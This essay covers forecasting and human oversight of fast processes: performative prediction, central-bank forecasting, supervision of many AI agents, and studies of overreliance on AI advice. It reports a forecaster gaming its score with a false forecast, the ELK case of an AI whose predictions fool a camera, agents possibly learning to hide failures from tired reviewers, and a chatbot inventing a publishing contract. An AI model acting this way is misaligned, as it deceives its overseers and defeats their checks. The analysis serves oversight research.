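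Forecasters could check their forecasts sooner by also predicting intermediate steps. If a model expects a new tax to cut traffic within a year by moving drivers onto buses, bus ticket sales would test that reasoning within weeks. Li and colleagues scored such steps in Freeciv and found that models that predicted the intermediate states better also tended to predict the effects of interventions better. Between 5 and 10 per cent of predictions beat the reference on the final answer but not on the intermediate steps, so checking only final answers would have missed the errors in those steps.

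### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast of heavy traffic can send drivers onto another road, so the traffic turns out light. Perdomo and colleagues (2020) named this performative prediction, where a prediction changes what it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes a cycle in which developers fit a model to the world, the world changes in response, and they have to fit the model again.

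Suppose that drivers respond to a published forecast like this:

actual delay in minutes = 30 − 0.5 × forecast delay

A forecast of 30 minutes leads to a delay of 15. If the forecaster then publishes each delay as the next forecast, the following delays are 22.5, 18.75 and about 20.6 minutes. They settle at 20, where the forecast comes true. If drivers react three times as strongly, so that the delay is 50 − 1.5 × the forecast, a forecast of 20 minutes would still come true. But a forecaster who starts at 30 gets a delay of 5, then 42.5, and the swings keep growing. An operator who corrects too strongly on late information produces the same instability.

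A predictor display also changes what happens. A reactor operator who sees that the water level is heading for its limit reduces the flow, so the prediction doesn't come true. This does no harm, because the display recalculates at once and only the operator is reacting to it. But a public forecast reaches thousands of people, who all react before the forecaster can revise it.

In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved that a forecast can influence an outcome and still match it, as the forecast of 20 minutes does in the example. But *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a forecast can match outcomes perfectly and still explain none of the differences between them. Suppose depositors are so nervous that a bank's chance of failing in a run equals whatever chance the forecaster publishes. A forecaster who gives every bank a 50 per cent chance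 will be exactly right, because half of them will fail, but the forecast won't identify which ones. A forecast of zero for every bank would be just as accurate, and no bank would fail. Accuracy therefore can't show which forecast is better, and whoever chooses between them is deciding how many banks fail.

A company might deliberately use its forecasts to influence what people do. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes how a firm can use "performative power" to steer people towards outcomes that are more profitable for it. An AI might also start to do this without anyone intending it. According to *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), this could happen if a model compares possible forecasts by the score it expects from each, because a forecast that makes itself come true scores well.

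The main remedy in *Joint Scoring Rules* is to ask for a separate forecast for each action people might take in response. A forecast affects the outcome by influencing which action people take, so holding the action fixed removes that effect. A predictor display also forecasts each action separately when it draws one path for each position of the stick.

The remedy can fail if the forecaster is optimizing its score. Suppose project A has a 50 per cent chance of success and project B has a 10 per cent chance. If the forecaster is honest about both, the client chooses A, and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.25. If it instead gives A a 5 per cent chance, the client chooses B, and an honest forecast for B has a much better expected score of 0.09. Because the client never tries A, the false forecast isn't discovered.

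*Joint Scoring Rules* proposes scoring two forecasters against each other, so that one gains exactly what the other loses. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the client to the more predictable project, because its rival can predict that project equally well. The evidence is limited to proofs and a toy experiment, so we don't know how the method would work with commercial forecasting systems.

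### Predicting the picture and not the truth

An operator who checks a rover's outline against the camera picture assumes that the actions taken to reach the gate don't alter the camera. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, describe a case where that assumption fails.

Suppose an AI operates the machinery of a vault that holds a diamond. It can predict what the vault's camera will show after any series of actions, and people choose the series whose predicted video looks best. One predicted video shows the diamond safely on its stand, but only because a thief will have taken the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The AI has predicted the video accurately, but people who rely on it would approve actions that lead to the theft.

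Ordinary statistics can cause the same mistake without a thief. If a police force discourages victims from reporting crimes, recorded crime will fall, and a model that correctly forecasts the recorded figure will make the policy look like a success.

Training an AI to say whether the diamond is still there, using cases where people know the answer, could teach it either of two habits. It could report what it knows, or it could report what a person watching the video would believe. Both habits give the same answer whenever people can tell what happened, and differ only when the video misleads them. Christiano, Cotra and Xu look for a training method that would favour the honest habit. One idea is to penalise slow answers, on the grounds that working out what a person would believe takes extra computing. But they argue that if the AI understands the world very differently from people, translating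 its knowledge honestly might take even longer. They describe a similar counterexample to each of their proposals, so they offer no method that works in the worst case.

More cameras, or a guard who checks the stand by hand, would catch a simple trick, which may be enough for many practical purposes. They help less against an AI that searches through a huge number of plans, because it may find one that fools every check.

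In the puzzle, the AI has already worked out where the diamond is, but current models often fail to work out hidden facts. Li and colleagues asked models to infer three of the game's hidden rules, such as how often disasters strike, from the reports they had read. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and the estimated ceiling is 0.93, the best model scored 0.17. With the manual and tools, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.52.

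## Can forecasts let people steer a process that moves faster than they do?

An accurate forecast may not help the person in charge, because a process can outrun people in two ways. Control is delay-limited when the process responds late. A supertanker captain makes few decisions, but each takes minutes to have its full effect, so the captain has to act well before seeing the result. Control is rate-limited when the process involves more decisions than a person can consider, even if each takes effect at once.

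Predictor displays worked for processes limited by delay, because they make up for late information. They can't increase the rate at which a person takes in information. Seeing further down the trail didn't change the part of the mountain biker's error that came from this rate limit. Similarly, someone who can read 60 forecasts an hour will still read 60 an hour if the forecasts arrive a day early.

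### Interest rates and the long wait

A central bank steers inflation, the rate at which prices rise, mainly by setting a short-term interest rate. When it raises the rate, borrowing costs more, people and firms spend less, and prices rise more slowly, but this takes many months. The bank also learns about the economy late. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, explains that most economic data arrive with a lag and that statisticians often revise them. A central bank therefore faces delays both in observing the economy and in affecting it, like someone driving a Moon rover from Earth.

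The crossover formula gives a rough estimate of how much this delay limits the bank. If a change in the interest rate takes two years to work, and the bank responds only to inflation it has already observed, then with a 30-degree phase margin the crossover frequency is at most 1.05/2, or about 0.5 radians per year. That is one full swing every twelve years, or three years from the middle of a swing to its peak. The figure is only illustrative, because an economy is not an integrator with a fixed delay. By comparison, the surge of inflation that began in mid-2021 peaked in Britain after about a year and a half.

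Central banks therefore act on forecasts. Svensson (2020), in *What Rule for the Federal Reserve?*, calls the method forecast targeting. The bank sets today's interest rate and plans its path over the next few years so that the resulting forecasts of inflation and unemployment "look good", meaning that they stay as close as possible to the inflation target and to the lowest unemployment rate the economy can sustain.

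Suppose a central bank's staff forecast inflation and unemployment under three interest-rate paths. The inflation target is 2 per cent and the sustainable unemployment rate is 4.5 per cent. The numbers in the table are invented. Its last two columns give the mean squared gap, which is the average of the squared distances between the forecast and the goal.

| Path for the interest rate | Inflation after 1, 2 and 3 years (%) | Unemployment after 1, 2 and 3 years (%) | Inflation gap | Unemployment gap |
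|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it unchanged | 3.5, 3.0, 2.8 | 4.5, 4.4, 4.4 | 1.30 | 0.01 |
| Raise it by 1 point | 3.4, 2.4, 2.0 | 4.7, 5.0, 4.8 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| Raise it by 3 points | 3.2, 1.6, 1.0 | 5.2, 6.3, 6.0 | 0.87 | 1.99 |

If the bank cares equally about both goals, the one-point rise is best, with a total of 0.83. Leaving the rate unchanged would be better only if the bank gave unemployment about five times as much weight as inflation. The people who set the rate still have to decide how much each goal matters, because the forecasts can't determine that.

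The Bank of England has often described a simpler test, which is whether inflation is forecast to be 2.0 per cent eight quarters ahead. Woodford (2007), who describes this test in *The Case for Forecast Targeting as a Monetary Policy Strategy*, adds that the Bank's actual decisions are more complicated.

Unlike a rover, an economy responds to the forecast itself. According to Svensson, today's interest rate has very little direct effect on spending and prices, which depend mostly on the rates people expect over the coming years. The central banks of New Zealand, Norway and Sweden therefore publish their planned interest-rate paths. If traders understand how a bank reacts to the inflation forecast, news that raises the forecast pushes up longer-term rates before the bank meets.

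### A pilot's model for economists

Kleinman (1974), a control engineer, tried to apply the theory of piloting directly to economic policy in *Towards Modeling Human Information Processing and Control in Economic Systems*. The paper starts from an optimal control model of a trained person steering a vehicle. The person estimates the vehicle's state when the latest information left it, projects that estimate forward over the delay using an internal model (their knowledge of how the vehicle responds), and acts on the projected state. The optimal control model had matched the performance of pilots and gunners well, with a human delay of about 0.2 seconds.

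Kleinman expected the structure to carry over to economics but not the numbers. The delay in getting information would be much longer than the person's own mental delay, and rapid changes might be limited by what the public would accept rather than by sluggish muscles. In a pattern much like move-and-wait, policymakers would gather information for a long time, decide, and then wait and see. People do the same on submarines and supertankers, which respond slowly enough to give them time to think.

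The main obstacle was the internal model, because nobody understood the economy's behaviour nearly as well as the physical laws that aircraft obey. Kleinman did not work through an economic example, but suggested starting with something small, such as the daily adjustment of one commodity's price.

The model does include a test of whether an internal model is wrong, in which the controller compares each new observation with the one it expected. If the internal model is right, the errors are noise, and one doesn't help predict the next. If they keep falling on the same side, the internal model needs changing. Six errors in a row on the same side would happen by chance only about 3 per cent of the time. This holds for forecasts one step ahead, but forecasts for a year ahead overlap, so a single shock can push several off in the same direction.

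### The errors of 2021 and 2022

British inflation reached 11.1 per cent in late 2022. According to the Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), this was more than 8 percentage points above the Bank's forecasts from mid-2021. Bernanke puts the typical error (root mean squared error) of the Bank's one-year-ahead forecasts at 0.64 percentage points from 2015 to 2019 and 4.60 from the second quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2023.

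Other forecasters did about as badly. Over the later period, the typical error was 4.99 points at the European Central Bank, 5.01 at Sweden's central bank and 3.07 at Canada's. The average of private forecasts for Britain was off by 4.67 points, and its errors had a correlation of 0.97 with the Bank of England's, so consulting those forecasts would have told the Bank almost nothing new. *Forecasting for monetary policy*, a 2025 evaluation, also finds that the Bank's inflation forecasts stayed accurate relative to common benchmarks.

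Most of the error at the peak came from events that no economic model contained. The Bank of England attributes about half of the error to energy prices, which rose sharply after Russia invaded Ukraine, and most of the rest to other global factors. These events were like the gusts in the tracking experiments.

The later errors are harder to excuse. After 2022 the Bank repeatedly underestimated medium-term inflation and wage growth. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026), in *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?*, argue that "tardy reactions also mattered". They show that a run of large and growing one-step-ahead errors in the same direction was enough to estimate how the trend had changed. This is close to Kleinman's test. A forecaster who reacted that quickly would also sometimes mistake a passing shock for a new trend, so the benefit is smaller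 than it looks in hindsight.

The central banks kept control of inflation even though their forecasts became less accurate. With hindsight, all seven that Bernanke compared were slow to raise interest rates. They started in late 2021 or early 2022, and the Bank of England's rate eventually reached 5.25 per cent. Woodford had argued that a bank can offset any drift in inflation over several years if it can measure prices reasonably well and has an instrument that eventually moves them in a known direction. When foresight fails in a delay-limited process, feedback still works, but the correction comes later and the harm is greater.

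### What Bernanke found

The Bank of England commissioned the 2024 review from Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve. He and his team held about 60 interviews, and he spent three weeks at the Bank. He concluded that unusually large errors were probably inevitable in those years, and that the most serious problems were in the Bank's tools.

Some key software was out of date, and the main economic model had significant shortcomings. Staff often had to move results from one model to another by hand. Preparing each quarterly forecast, which takes about six weeks, left them too little time to maintain the models. They also built each forecast by adjusting the previous one and used their own judgment to cover faults in the models. Bernanke thought these habits could make them slower to recognise that the economy had changed.

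Bernanke also found that the committee can't choose a policy from a single forecast. A forecast of high inflation is a reason for a higher interest rate, but it doesn't show how high the rate should be or for how long. To decide that, the committee needs a conditional forecast for each option, as in the table of three paths. He recommended that the Bank regularly prepare such alternative scenarios. Some staff worried about the time this would take.

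Another difficulty is that a forecast has to assume what its users will do. Kelley's predictor instrument had to assume how the operator would move the stick next. The Bank of England's main forecast assumes that the Bank's interest rate will follow the path financial markets expect, even if the committee that sets the rate disagrees. Assumptions like this, taken from outside the Bank, partly explain why it forecast a long, mild recession in November 2022 that never came.

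The Bank of England (2024) promised to act on all 12 of the review's recommendations. In April 2026, unusually, it published three scenarios with no central forecast. In the speech *Central reservations*, Taylor (2026), a member of the Bank's rate-setting committee, supports using scenarios but defends the central forecast. He notes that market expectations have predicted interest rates very poorly for about twenty years, so the assumption that rates will follow them needs replacing. But scenarios alone don't show which future is most likely, and a committee needs to know that too.

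### Thirty thousand agents

The Bank's committee has weeks to discuss one number, but people who oversee AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, may have to follow many at once. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents ran at once on one of its internal platforms.

Suppose that each agent makes one consequential choice an hour, and that a person needs one minute to read a forecast of what the choice would cause. Both rates are assumptions and do not come from Anthropic. The number of people needed is:

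readers = agents × choices per agent per hour × minutes per forecast / 60

This gives 30,000 × 1 × 1 / 60, or 500 people reading at all times. Agents work at night and at weekends, so a company would need about 2,100 readers if each read for 40 hours a week. If agents made a consequential choice only once a day, 21 people reading at a time would be enough. If each forecast took ten minutes to consider properly, the original 500 would become 5,000.

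Earlier warning makes almost no difference. If all forecasts arrived an hour ahead, one person could read 60 of them before the first choice took effect, enough to cover the first 7.2 seconds of the agents' work.

Shorter forecasts would help, but a person who spends six seconds on each can do little more than accept it. A second AI could read them all, but then it would be making the decisions. This limit already seems to matter. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

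Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, shows how much such a bottleneck limits the overall speedup. If review takes a fifth of the time needed to produce a piece of software, and AI makes everything else ten times as fast, the whole job takes 0.2 + 0.8/10, or 28 per cent, of the original time. Even if everything else took no time, the job could become only five times as fast unless review also took less time.

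### Setting goals and limits

People and firms in an economy make far more decisions an hour than 30,000 agents do, and central bankers review almost none of them. They set one interest rate that affects nearly all borrowers, then watch totals that change slowly. Their control is therefore limited by how long a rate change takes to have an effect, rather than by how fast they can review decisions, and forecasts are useful for dealing with that delay.

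Sheridan called the general arrangement supervisory control. The person plans, instructs the computer, watches the results and steps in when necessary, while the computer makes the moment-to-moment corrections. A supervisor of AI agents might set a budget, a list of permitted actions and the number of agents that may run. They could then ask for a single forecast, such as how many customer complaints to expect next week if the budget doubled. The supervisor still chooses the goal, the limits and when to intervene, but not each agent's individual actions.

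The operators of Hall's underwater vehicle worked this way, and it improved their performance when the link was slow. But a path through hoops is easier to specify in advance than limits on a more complicated process.

The dispute over the Taylor rule shows why. This rule, which the American economist John Taylor proposed in 1993, sets the Federal Reserve's interest rate by a formula:

interest rate = 2 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

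The output gap is the percentage by which the economy's output is above or below its potential. With inflation at 4 per cent and no gap, the formula gives an interest rate of 7 per cent. A computer could follow the rule without supervision, and anyone could check that it had. Bills in the US Congress in 2015 and 2017 would have made the Federal Reserve justify every departure from the rule.

Svensson objects that the formula leaves out everything except current inflation and output, including news that will obviously change both. He reports that no central bank has ever committed to such a rule. He would give the bank a fixed goal and let it choose the means, as long as it publishes its forecasts and reasons. Supervisors of agents face the same choice between a fixed limit, which is easy to check but goes out of date, and a broad goal, which the agents are left to interpret.

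Totals can also hide a single disaster. Interest rates influence the average borrower, and individual borrowers' mistakes are usually small. But one agent that deletes a hospital's records might not change any total that a supervisor watches until much later.

### Reviewing only the exceptions

A supervisor can have software pick out the choices that look dangerous and read only those. Suppose that one choice in 1,000 is harmful, or 30 of the 30,000 made each hour, and that the software catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Five or six people can read the 27 harmful choices and about 300 harmless ones it flags each hour. The other three harmful choices an hour, or 72 a day, go ahead unread.

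People still decide the flagged cases and, more importantly, set the threshold for flagging, while the forecaster determines the rest. If it overreacts to trivial actions, as the language models did in Freeciv, people will spend most of their time reading false alarms.

Random checks help measure what the filter misses. One person reading 480 randomly chosen forecasts a day would have a 38 per cent chance of seeing at least one harmful choice on the first day, and a 99 per cent chance within ten days. The checks would show how common harm is, though they wouldn't stop any particular harm.

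A warning is also useless if nobody reads it. On 1 August 2012, a faulty software installation at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, sent millions of unintended orders to the market. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The company lost more than 460 million dollars in about 45 minutes.

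### Veto windows

A veto window lets a machine's chosen action go ahead unless somebody objects in time, so the person decides only whether to object.

A longer window gives more time for each choice, but the number of choices waiting grows in proportion. At one choice a minute, a single reader could consider 60 of the 30,000 choices in a one-hour window and 1,440 of the 720,000 in a 24-hour window, which is 0.2 per cent in both cases. Windows therefore suit processes with few decisions and long delays.

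British ministers make hundreds of detailed regulations a year that stay in force unless either House of Parliament objects, usually within 40 days. The House of Commons rejected one in October 1979 and then none for at least the next four decades. This suggests that a formal power to object seldom changes the outcome when there are many decisions and objecting takes effort. It doesn't prove that members weren't paying attention, since governments usually have a majority and ministers may avoid regulations that would provoke a fight.

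Time to intervene is useful only if people can understand the problem before that time runs out. Knight's staff could have stopped their system at any moment, but they didn't know what was wrong with it. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which made matters worse.

### Trading halts

A trading halt stops a whole market at once. People at the exchange set the trigger in advance, often a certain fall in prices, and a computer applies it, so they don't have to spot the danger themselves. During the pause, people can decide whether to cancel orders, look for the cause or arrange to buy.

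On 6 May 2010 American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within minutes. US regulators reported later that year that an automatic rule had paused trading in the main share-index future for five seconds. Selling pressure eased during the pause, buyers returned, and the price soon began to recover. Five seconds gives people little time to think, so the pause probably helped mainly by letting orders accumulate and breaking a chain of automatic reactions. Some individual shares, which had no such pause, went on to fall much further.

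China's experience shows that a halt can also make things worse. In January 2016 its stock exchanges introduced a 15-minute pause after a 5 per cent fall and closed for the day after a 7 per cent fall. The market hit both limits on the first day of trading. Three days later it closed less than half an hour after opening, and the regulator suspended the scheme that evening. A common explanation is that traders forecast the next halt and rushed to sell before it could trap them, which brought it on sooner.

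Halting agents also works only if they can stop safely. A market can close for fifteen minutes, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's data may leave the data in a worse state than if it had finished.

### Slowing the process

People can instead make the process wait for them, as in move-and-wait. Readers would still decide every consequential choice, but with 20 of them working at a time and reading 1,200 forecasts an hour between them, each of the 30,000 agents could make only one such choice every 25 hours.

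Slowing everything is unlikely to last, because people use agents for their speed. A company could slow down only the choices that it can't reverse and let agents make the others at full speed. If one choice in 100 were irreversible, people would have to decide 300 an hour. Five readers could spend a minute on each, and 50 readers could spend ten minutes. Someone would have to decide beforehand which kinds of choice count as irreversible, and a mistake could let the most dangerous choices through at full speed.

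## Do people who are given AI forecasts still exercise judgment?

When a company makes its AI agents wait for approval, the people in charge have time to read the forecasts. They may use that time to weigh the outcomes, or they may just approve whichever option has the best forecast. An observer would see no difference, because a person gives the approval either way.

### Choosing outcomes or ratifying them

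Some researchers expect forecasts to free people to choose. In *Prediction Machines* (2018), the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb argue that AI makes prediction cheaper and so makes human judgment, which they define as working out how much each possible outcome matters, more valuable. A weather forecast gives the chance of rain, but each person still has to decide whether staying dry is worth carrying an umbrella, so they lose no control by leaving the meteorology to someone else.

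Others think that whoever prepares the forecast has already made much of the choice. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, accepts that AI can help people pursue plans they already have, but points out that many people are still working out what they want when they ask for help. By then, an AI system may have ranked the options and replaced what matters with something measurable, such as using a predicted cost to stand for a family's need or a score to stand for a person's merit.

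In the earlier table of three interest-rate paths, the committee's decision depends on which options and horizon the staff include, even though its goals stay the same. Over three years, the one-point rise was best. If the staff had forecast only the first year, the three-point rise would have come out slightly ahead, with a total gap of 1.93 against 2.00, because most of the harm to employment comes later. If they had left out the one-point rise, the best remaining path would have been to keep the rate unchanged.

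*Who's Sense is This?* (Cheng and Houben, 2026), a short argument without data, suggests that people may settle on an AI's interpretation too early, while their own understanding is still vague. For example, an AI that helps detectives might link clues by making assumptions, and the detectives might then look for evidence that fits those links.

### The illusion of opting

Ji takes three terms from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. People opt when they make a life-changing decision knowing that they are giving up another life. They convert when someone coerces them into a new outlook. They drift when they commit themselves through small steps without noticing. Ji argues that, even when people have many options, AI can make converting or drifting look like opting, because they still click, apply or agree at every stage.

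One of Ji's examples is a student who chooses computer science because AI seems to make the subject valuable, while AI is also automating the simpler work that new graduates used to do. A forecast of the student's chances of getting a job might be useful, but it can't show what becoming a programmer would be like, since the experience may change what the student values. Ji worries most about people with few trusted advisers and little room for error, who may rely on a single recommendation.

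Ji says AI systems should make clear what they can't know and which values they assume. Ji also says their advice should fit people's circumstances, including how well each person could absorb a mistake, and that when a recommended path fails, institutions should help people return to the alternatives they gave up, for example by offering second chances.

Ji concedes that families, teachers and markets have always shaped what people hope for. Ji claims AI is different because it compresses these slow, varied influences into one fast path, but offers no data to show that it does. An AI adviser may also give people with few advisers more options, so its overall effect on them could be good or bad.

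Ji opens with the case of a security guard in China who wrote poems. A chatbot convinced him that it had negotiated a publishing contract for him. He prepared for a meeting that never took place, then travelled to the company's office with more than 500 pages of chat records. This case doesn't settle the matter either, because the chatbot had made up the contract, and the harm came from false information rather than an accurate forecast.

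Ji's argument is mostly about decisions that change the person making them. Steering a rover isn't that kind of decision, but Ji's point about who chooses the options also applies to ordinary decisions, as the interest-rate example shows.

### What trials of forecasting assistants measured

Neither view is based on watching people use forecasts. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes an early trial with 991 people recruited online. In November 2023, they forecast six quantities for the end of the year, including a share index and the numbers of commercial flights and of refugees and migrants reaching Europe by sea.

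One group could consult GPT-4-Turbo, then a leading language model, which the researchers had instructed to reason like a superforecaster. A second group could consult the same model, but instructed to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened before. A control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts.

People with the good assistant made errors 24 per cent smaller than the control group's, and people with the biased one made errors 28 per cent smaller. The difference between the two assistants was not significant. One question strongly affected this result. Without it, the reductions were 41 per cent with the good assistant and 29 per cent with the biased one.

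The biased assistant's own forecasts were poor. When the researchers asked each assistant directly, the biased one overestimated the number of flights by 46 per cent, while the good one underestimated it by 4 per cent. Yet people with the biased assistant made the smallest errors on that question. They may have discounted its forecast, or it may have given better answers in conversation. The trial can't distinguish these explanations because participants didn't record a forecast before consulting the assistant. The trial measured accuracy, which can improve whether people judge the advice or copy it.

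In a later pilot study, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) tried to see how people worked with the AI. Seventy-eight adults in teams of three forecast events on the prediction market Polymarket. Some teams had no AI, and the others used one of four language models. Each person entered their own forecasts, and Ming later sorted the AI users into three groups by how they had worked. The table gives average Brier scores multiplied by 100. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 25.

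| Forecasters | Number of people | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| Used the AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 31.7 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| The four AI models alone, on average | | 5.5 |
| Market price | | 3.5 |

People who used the AI to check a guess did worse than they would have by answering 50 per cent to every question. Ming's notes suggest that they used it to strengthen their opinions rather than challenge them. Those who reasoned with the AI looked for reasons the forecast could be wrong, such as events the market might have missed, and left the data work to the model.

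Two of the groups have only nine people, and teammates' forecasts are unlikely to be independent. Nobody assigned the working styles, so good forecasters may simply have preferred to reason with the AI. Ming writes that the best group matched or beat the market, but its average error was slightly larger than the market's. The study recorded how people reached their forecasts, which is closer to observing judgment, but the scores measure accuracy.

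A more accurate forecast may not lead to a better decision. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a study of bakeries in which AI support improved sales forecasts and reduced waste but lowered overall sales. Staff may have baked little more than the forecast and run out on busy days. Someone has to decide whether less waste is worth the lost sales, and we can't tell from forecast accuracy whether anyone made that decision.

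Another approach is to record people's forecasts before and after they receive advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes a game in which participants act as city managers, make a forecast, see advice from an AI or a human expert, and forecast again. The size of the revision measures how much they relied on the advice, but not whether they exercised judgment, because someone could always move halfway towards the advice, right or wrong, without evaluating it.

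### When the advice is wrong

To measure judgment, researchers have to test whether people treat right and wrong advice differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that tried to do this. It explains that asking people about trust can't replace such tests, because people may trust a system because it agrees with them, or rely on one they distrust because they have no choice. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) likewise defines overreliance by what people do rather than how they feel.

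Twenty of the 22 studies had people decide, see the AI's advice and then decide again. This allows two measures. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their first answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong. Someone who always follows the AI scores 100 per cent on the first measure and zero on the second.

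*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested how 208 people responded to right and wrong verdicts from an AI fact-checker. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as people had used to build it. For each of eight claims, participants saw the AI's verdict and how certain it was, and some also saw a written explanation. They could click to read the two documents behind the verdict. They then had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

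Participants used the verdict 73 per cent of the time when it was right and 36 per cent when it was wrong, so they could partly tell right verdicts from wrong ones. Written explanations did not significantly change how often people used the verdicts. Almost two thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. In earlier studies where the evidence was behind external links, only 10 to 28 per cent of people clicked the links.

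Of these experiments, this one came closest to measuring judgment, but participants didn't answer before seeing the verdict, so someone who accepted a correct verdict may have already known the answer. Participants also received a flat payment, so they lost almost nothing by choosing more research, whereas every delay has consequences for a person in charge of a fast process. The AI was also wrong half the time, and as with the icing aid, people might check far less if it were rarely wrong.

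### Approving an agent's plan

Some AI agents show the user a plan before they act, much as a predictor display shows a path. In a 2025 experiment by Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju, 248 people used an agent for everyday tasks such as booking flights and paying by credit card. The agent wrote a plan, then carried it out step by step in a simulation, and the researchers varied how much people took part at each stage. The agents could work well when the plan was good and people were involved where necessary, but people easily trusted plans that only looked plausible. The researchers measured trust and task results, so the experiment doesn't show how carefully people examined the plans.

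A plan also shows less than a predictor display, because it lists the agent's intended actions and leaves the user to work out their consequences. The agent may also depart from the plan. Yet experienced software developers often treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026).

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI makes people worse at overseeing it. Users keep receiving requests for approval and eventually stop paying close attention. They also do less of the work themselves and lose the knowledge they would need to spot a mistake. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for its rare failures.

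Training could make the problem worse. Developers often use people's approval as a sign that an agent did well. If tired users approve plans that sound confident and are easy to skim, training may lead agents to write more of them. Agents could also learn which mistakes users tend to miss and hide their failures among them. Mitchell and colleagues raise this as a possibility but have not measured it.

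Much of the evidence they cite for declining skill comes from self-reports and short studies. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues measured skill more directly by comparing colonoscopies that Polish doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced AI to help find growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 per cent of these examinations before the introduction and 22.4 per cent after it. Other changes at the clinics may explain some of the fall, and spotting growths is a different skill from weighing forecasts.

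Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for people to evaluate, while an agent acts and needs permission as it goes. The second is that clearer explanations and records will solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but say that users seldom read them closely and that an explanation can be wrong. The third is that well-aligned AI won't need oversight. They answer that safety rules require oversight now, and that training on people's preferences works only if people notice what is wrong.

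The fact-checking experiment is some evidence against the strongest version of their argument, since most participants did check when the evidence was easy to reach. But the sessions lasted about half an hour, too short to show the effect of months of approvals. Staffing is another difficulty, because the breaks, task rotation and second reviewers that Mitchell and colleagues recommend would add to the hundreds of readers already needed in the earlier example.

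### Remedies

One way to reduce overreliance is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and other ways of making people think before accepting advice. Overreliance fell, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The benefits were greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

Committing to an answer first may also make people defensive, so that they look for support in whatever the AI says. The worst forecasters in Ming's study had already made a guess when they turned to the AI, though the results don't show that the guess caused their errors. Asking what evidence would change a person's mind, another of Mitchell and colleagues' suggestions, might help.

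In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), participants estimated the probability that white blood cells shown in images were blasts, an immature type of cell. They first practised with the true answers, and later saw an AI's prediction as feedback after each estimate. People are well calibrated if the events they call 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. Unlike final accuracy, the calibration of people's own estimates directly measures part of their judgment. If miscalibrated AI also improves people's calibration in other tasks, the AI that best trains a person's judgment may not be the one with the best-calibrated forecasts.

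An AI can also ask questions instead of giving answers. Ming tested this with 30 other people and a weak language model. Thirty per cent of them reasoned back and forth with the AI, compared with 21 per cent in the main study. Those who would probably have copied the AI's answers had none to copy, and they scored 14.9, about the same as people without AI. Participants rated their satisfaction at 1 or 2 out of 10.

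A less drastic option is to show the evidence for and against each outcome without recommending one. Warren and colleagues' experiment doesn't test this, because every participant also saw a verdict, but their pilot sessions offer a hint. When participants had the evidence and unlimited time to judge whether a claim was true, they often concentrated on the evidence and neglected the AI. The researchers then changed the question and added a time limit to make participants pay attention to the AI.

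In the studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, making people think first and offering a second opinion improved reliance on the AI. Showing how uncertain the AI was, or explaining its answer with examples, had no clear effect. Most of these results may not carry over to people in charge of real systems, since 20 of the 22 studies used novices and seven used a simulated AI.

### Testing whether the person still decides

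Researchers or employers can test whether someone controls a decision in name only by changing something that should affect it. They can change the person's goals, give them a deliberately wrong forecast, or take the AI away. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Anna, Ben and Carla manage bakeries. Each evening they choose a small or large batch of bread for the next day, and an AI forecasts the chance of high demand and suggests a batch. Over 100 ordinary evenings, each manager writes down a choice, sees the AI's suggestion and then decides. Each manager's first choice is right on 70 evenings, and the AI's is right on 80. On 24 evenings only the AI is right, and on 14 only the manager is. Anna considers each case, Ben always follows the AI and Carla always keeps her first choice.

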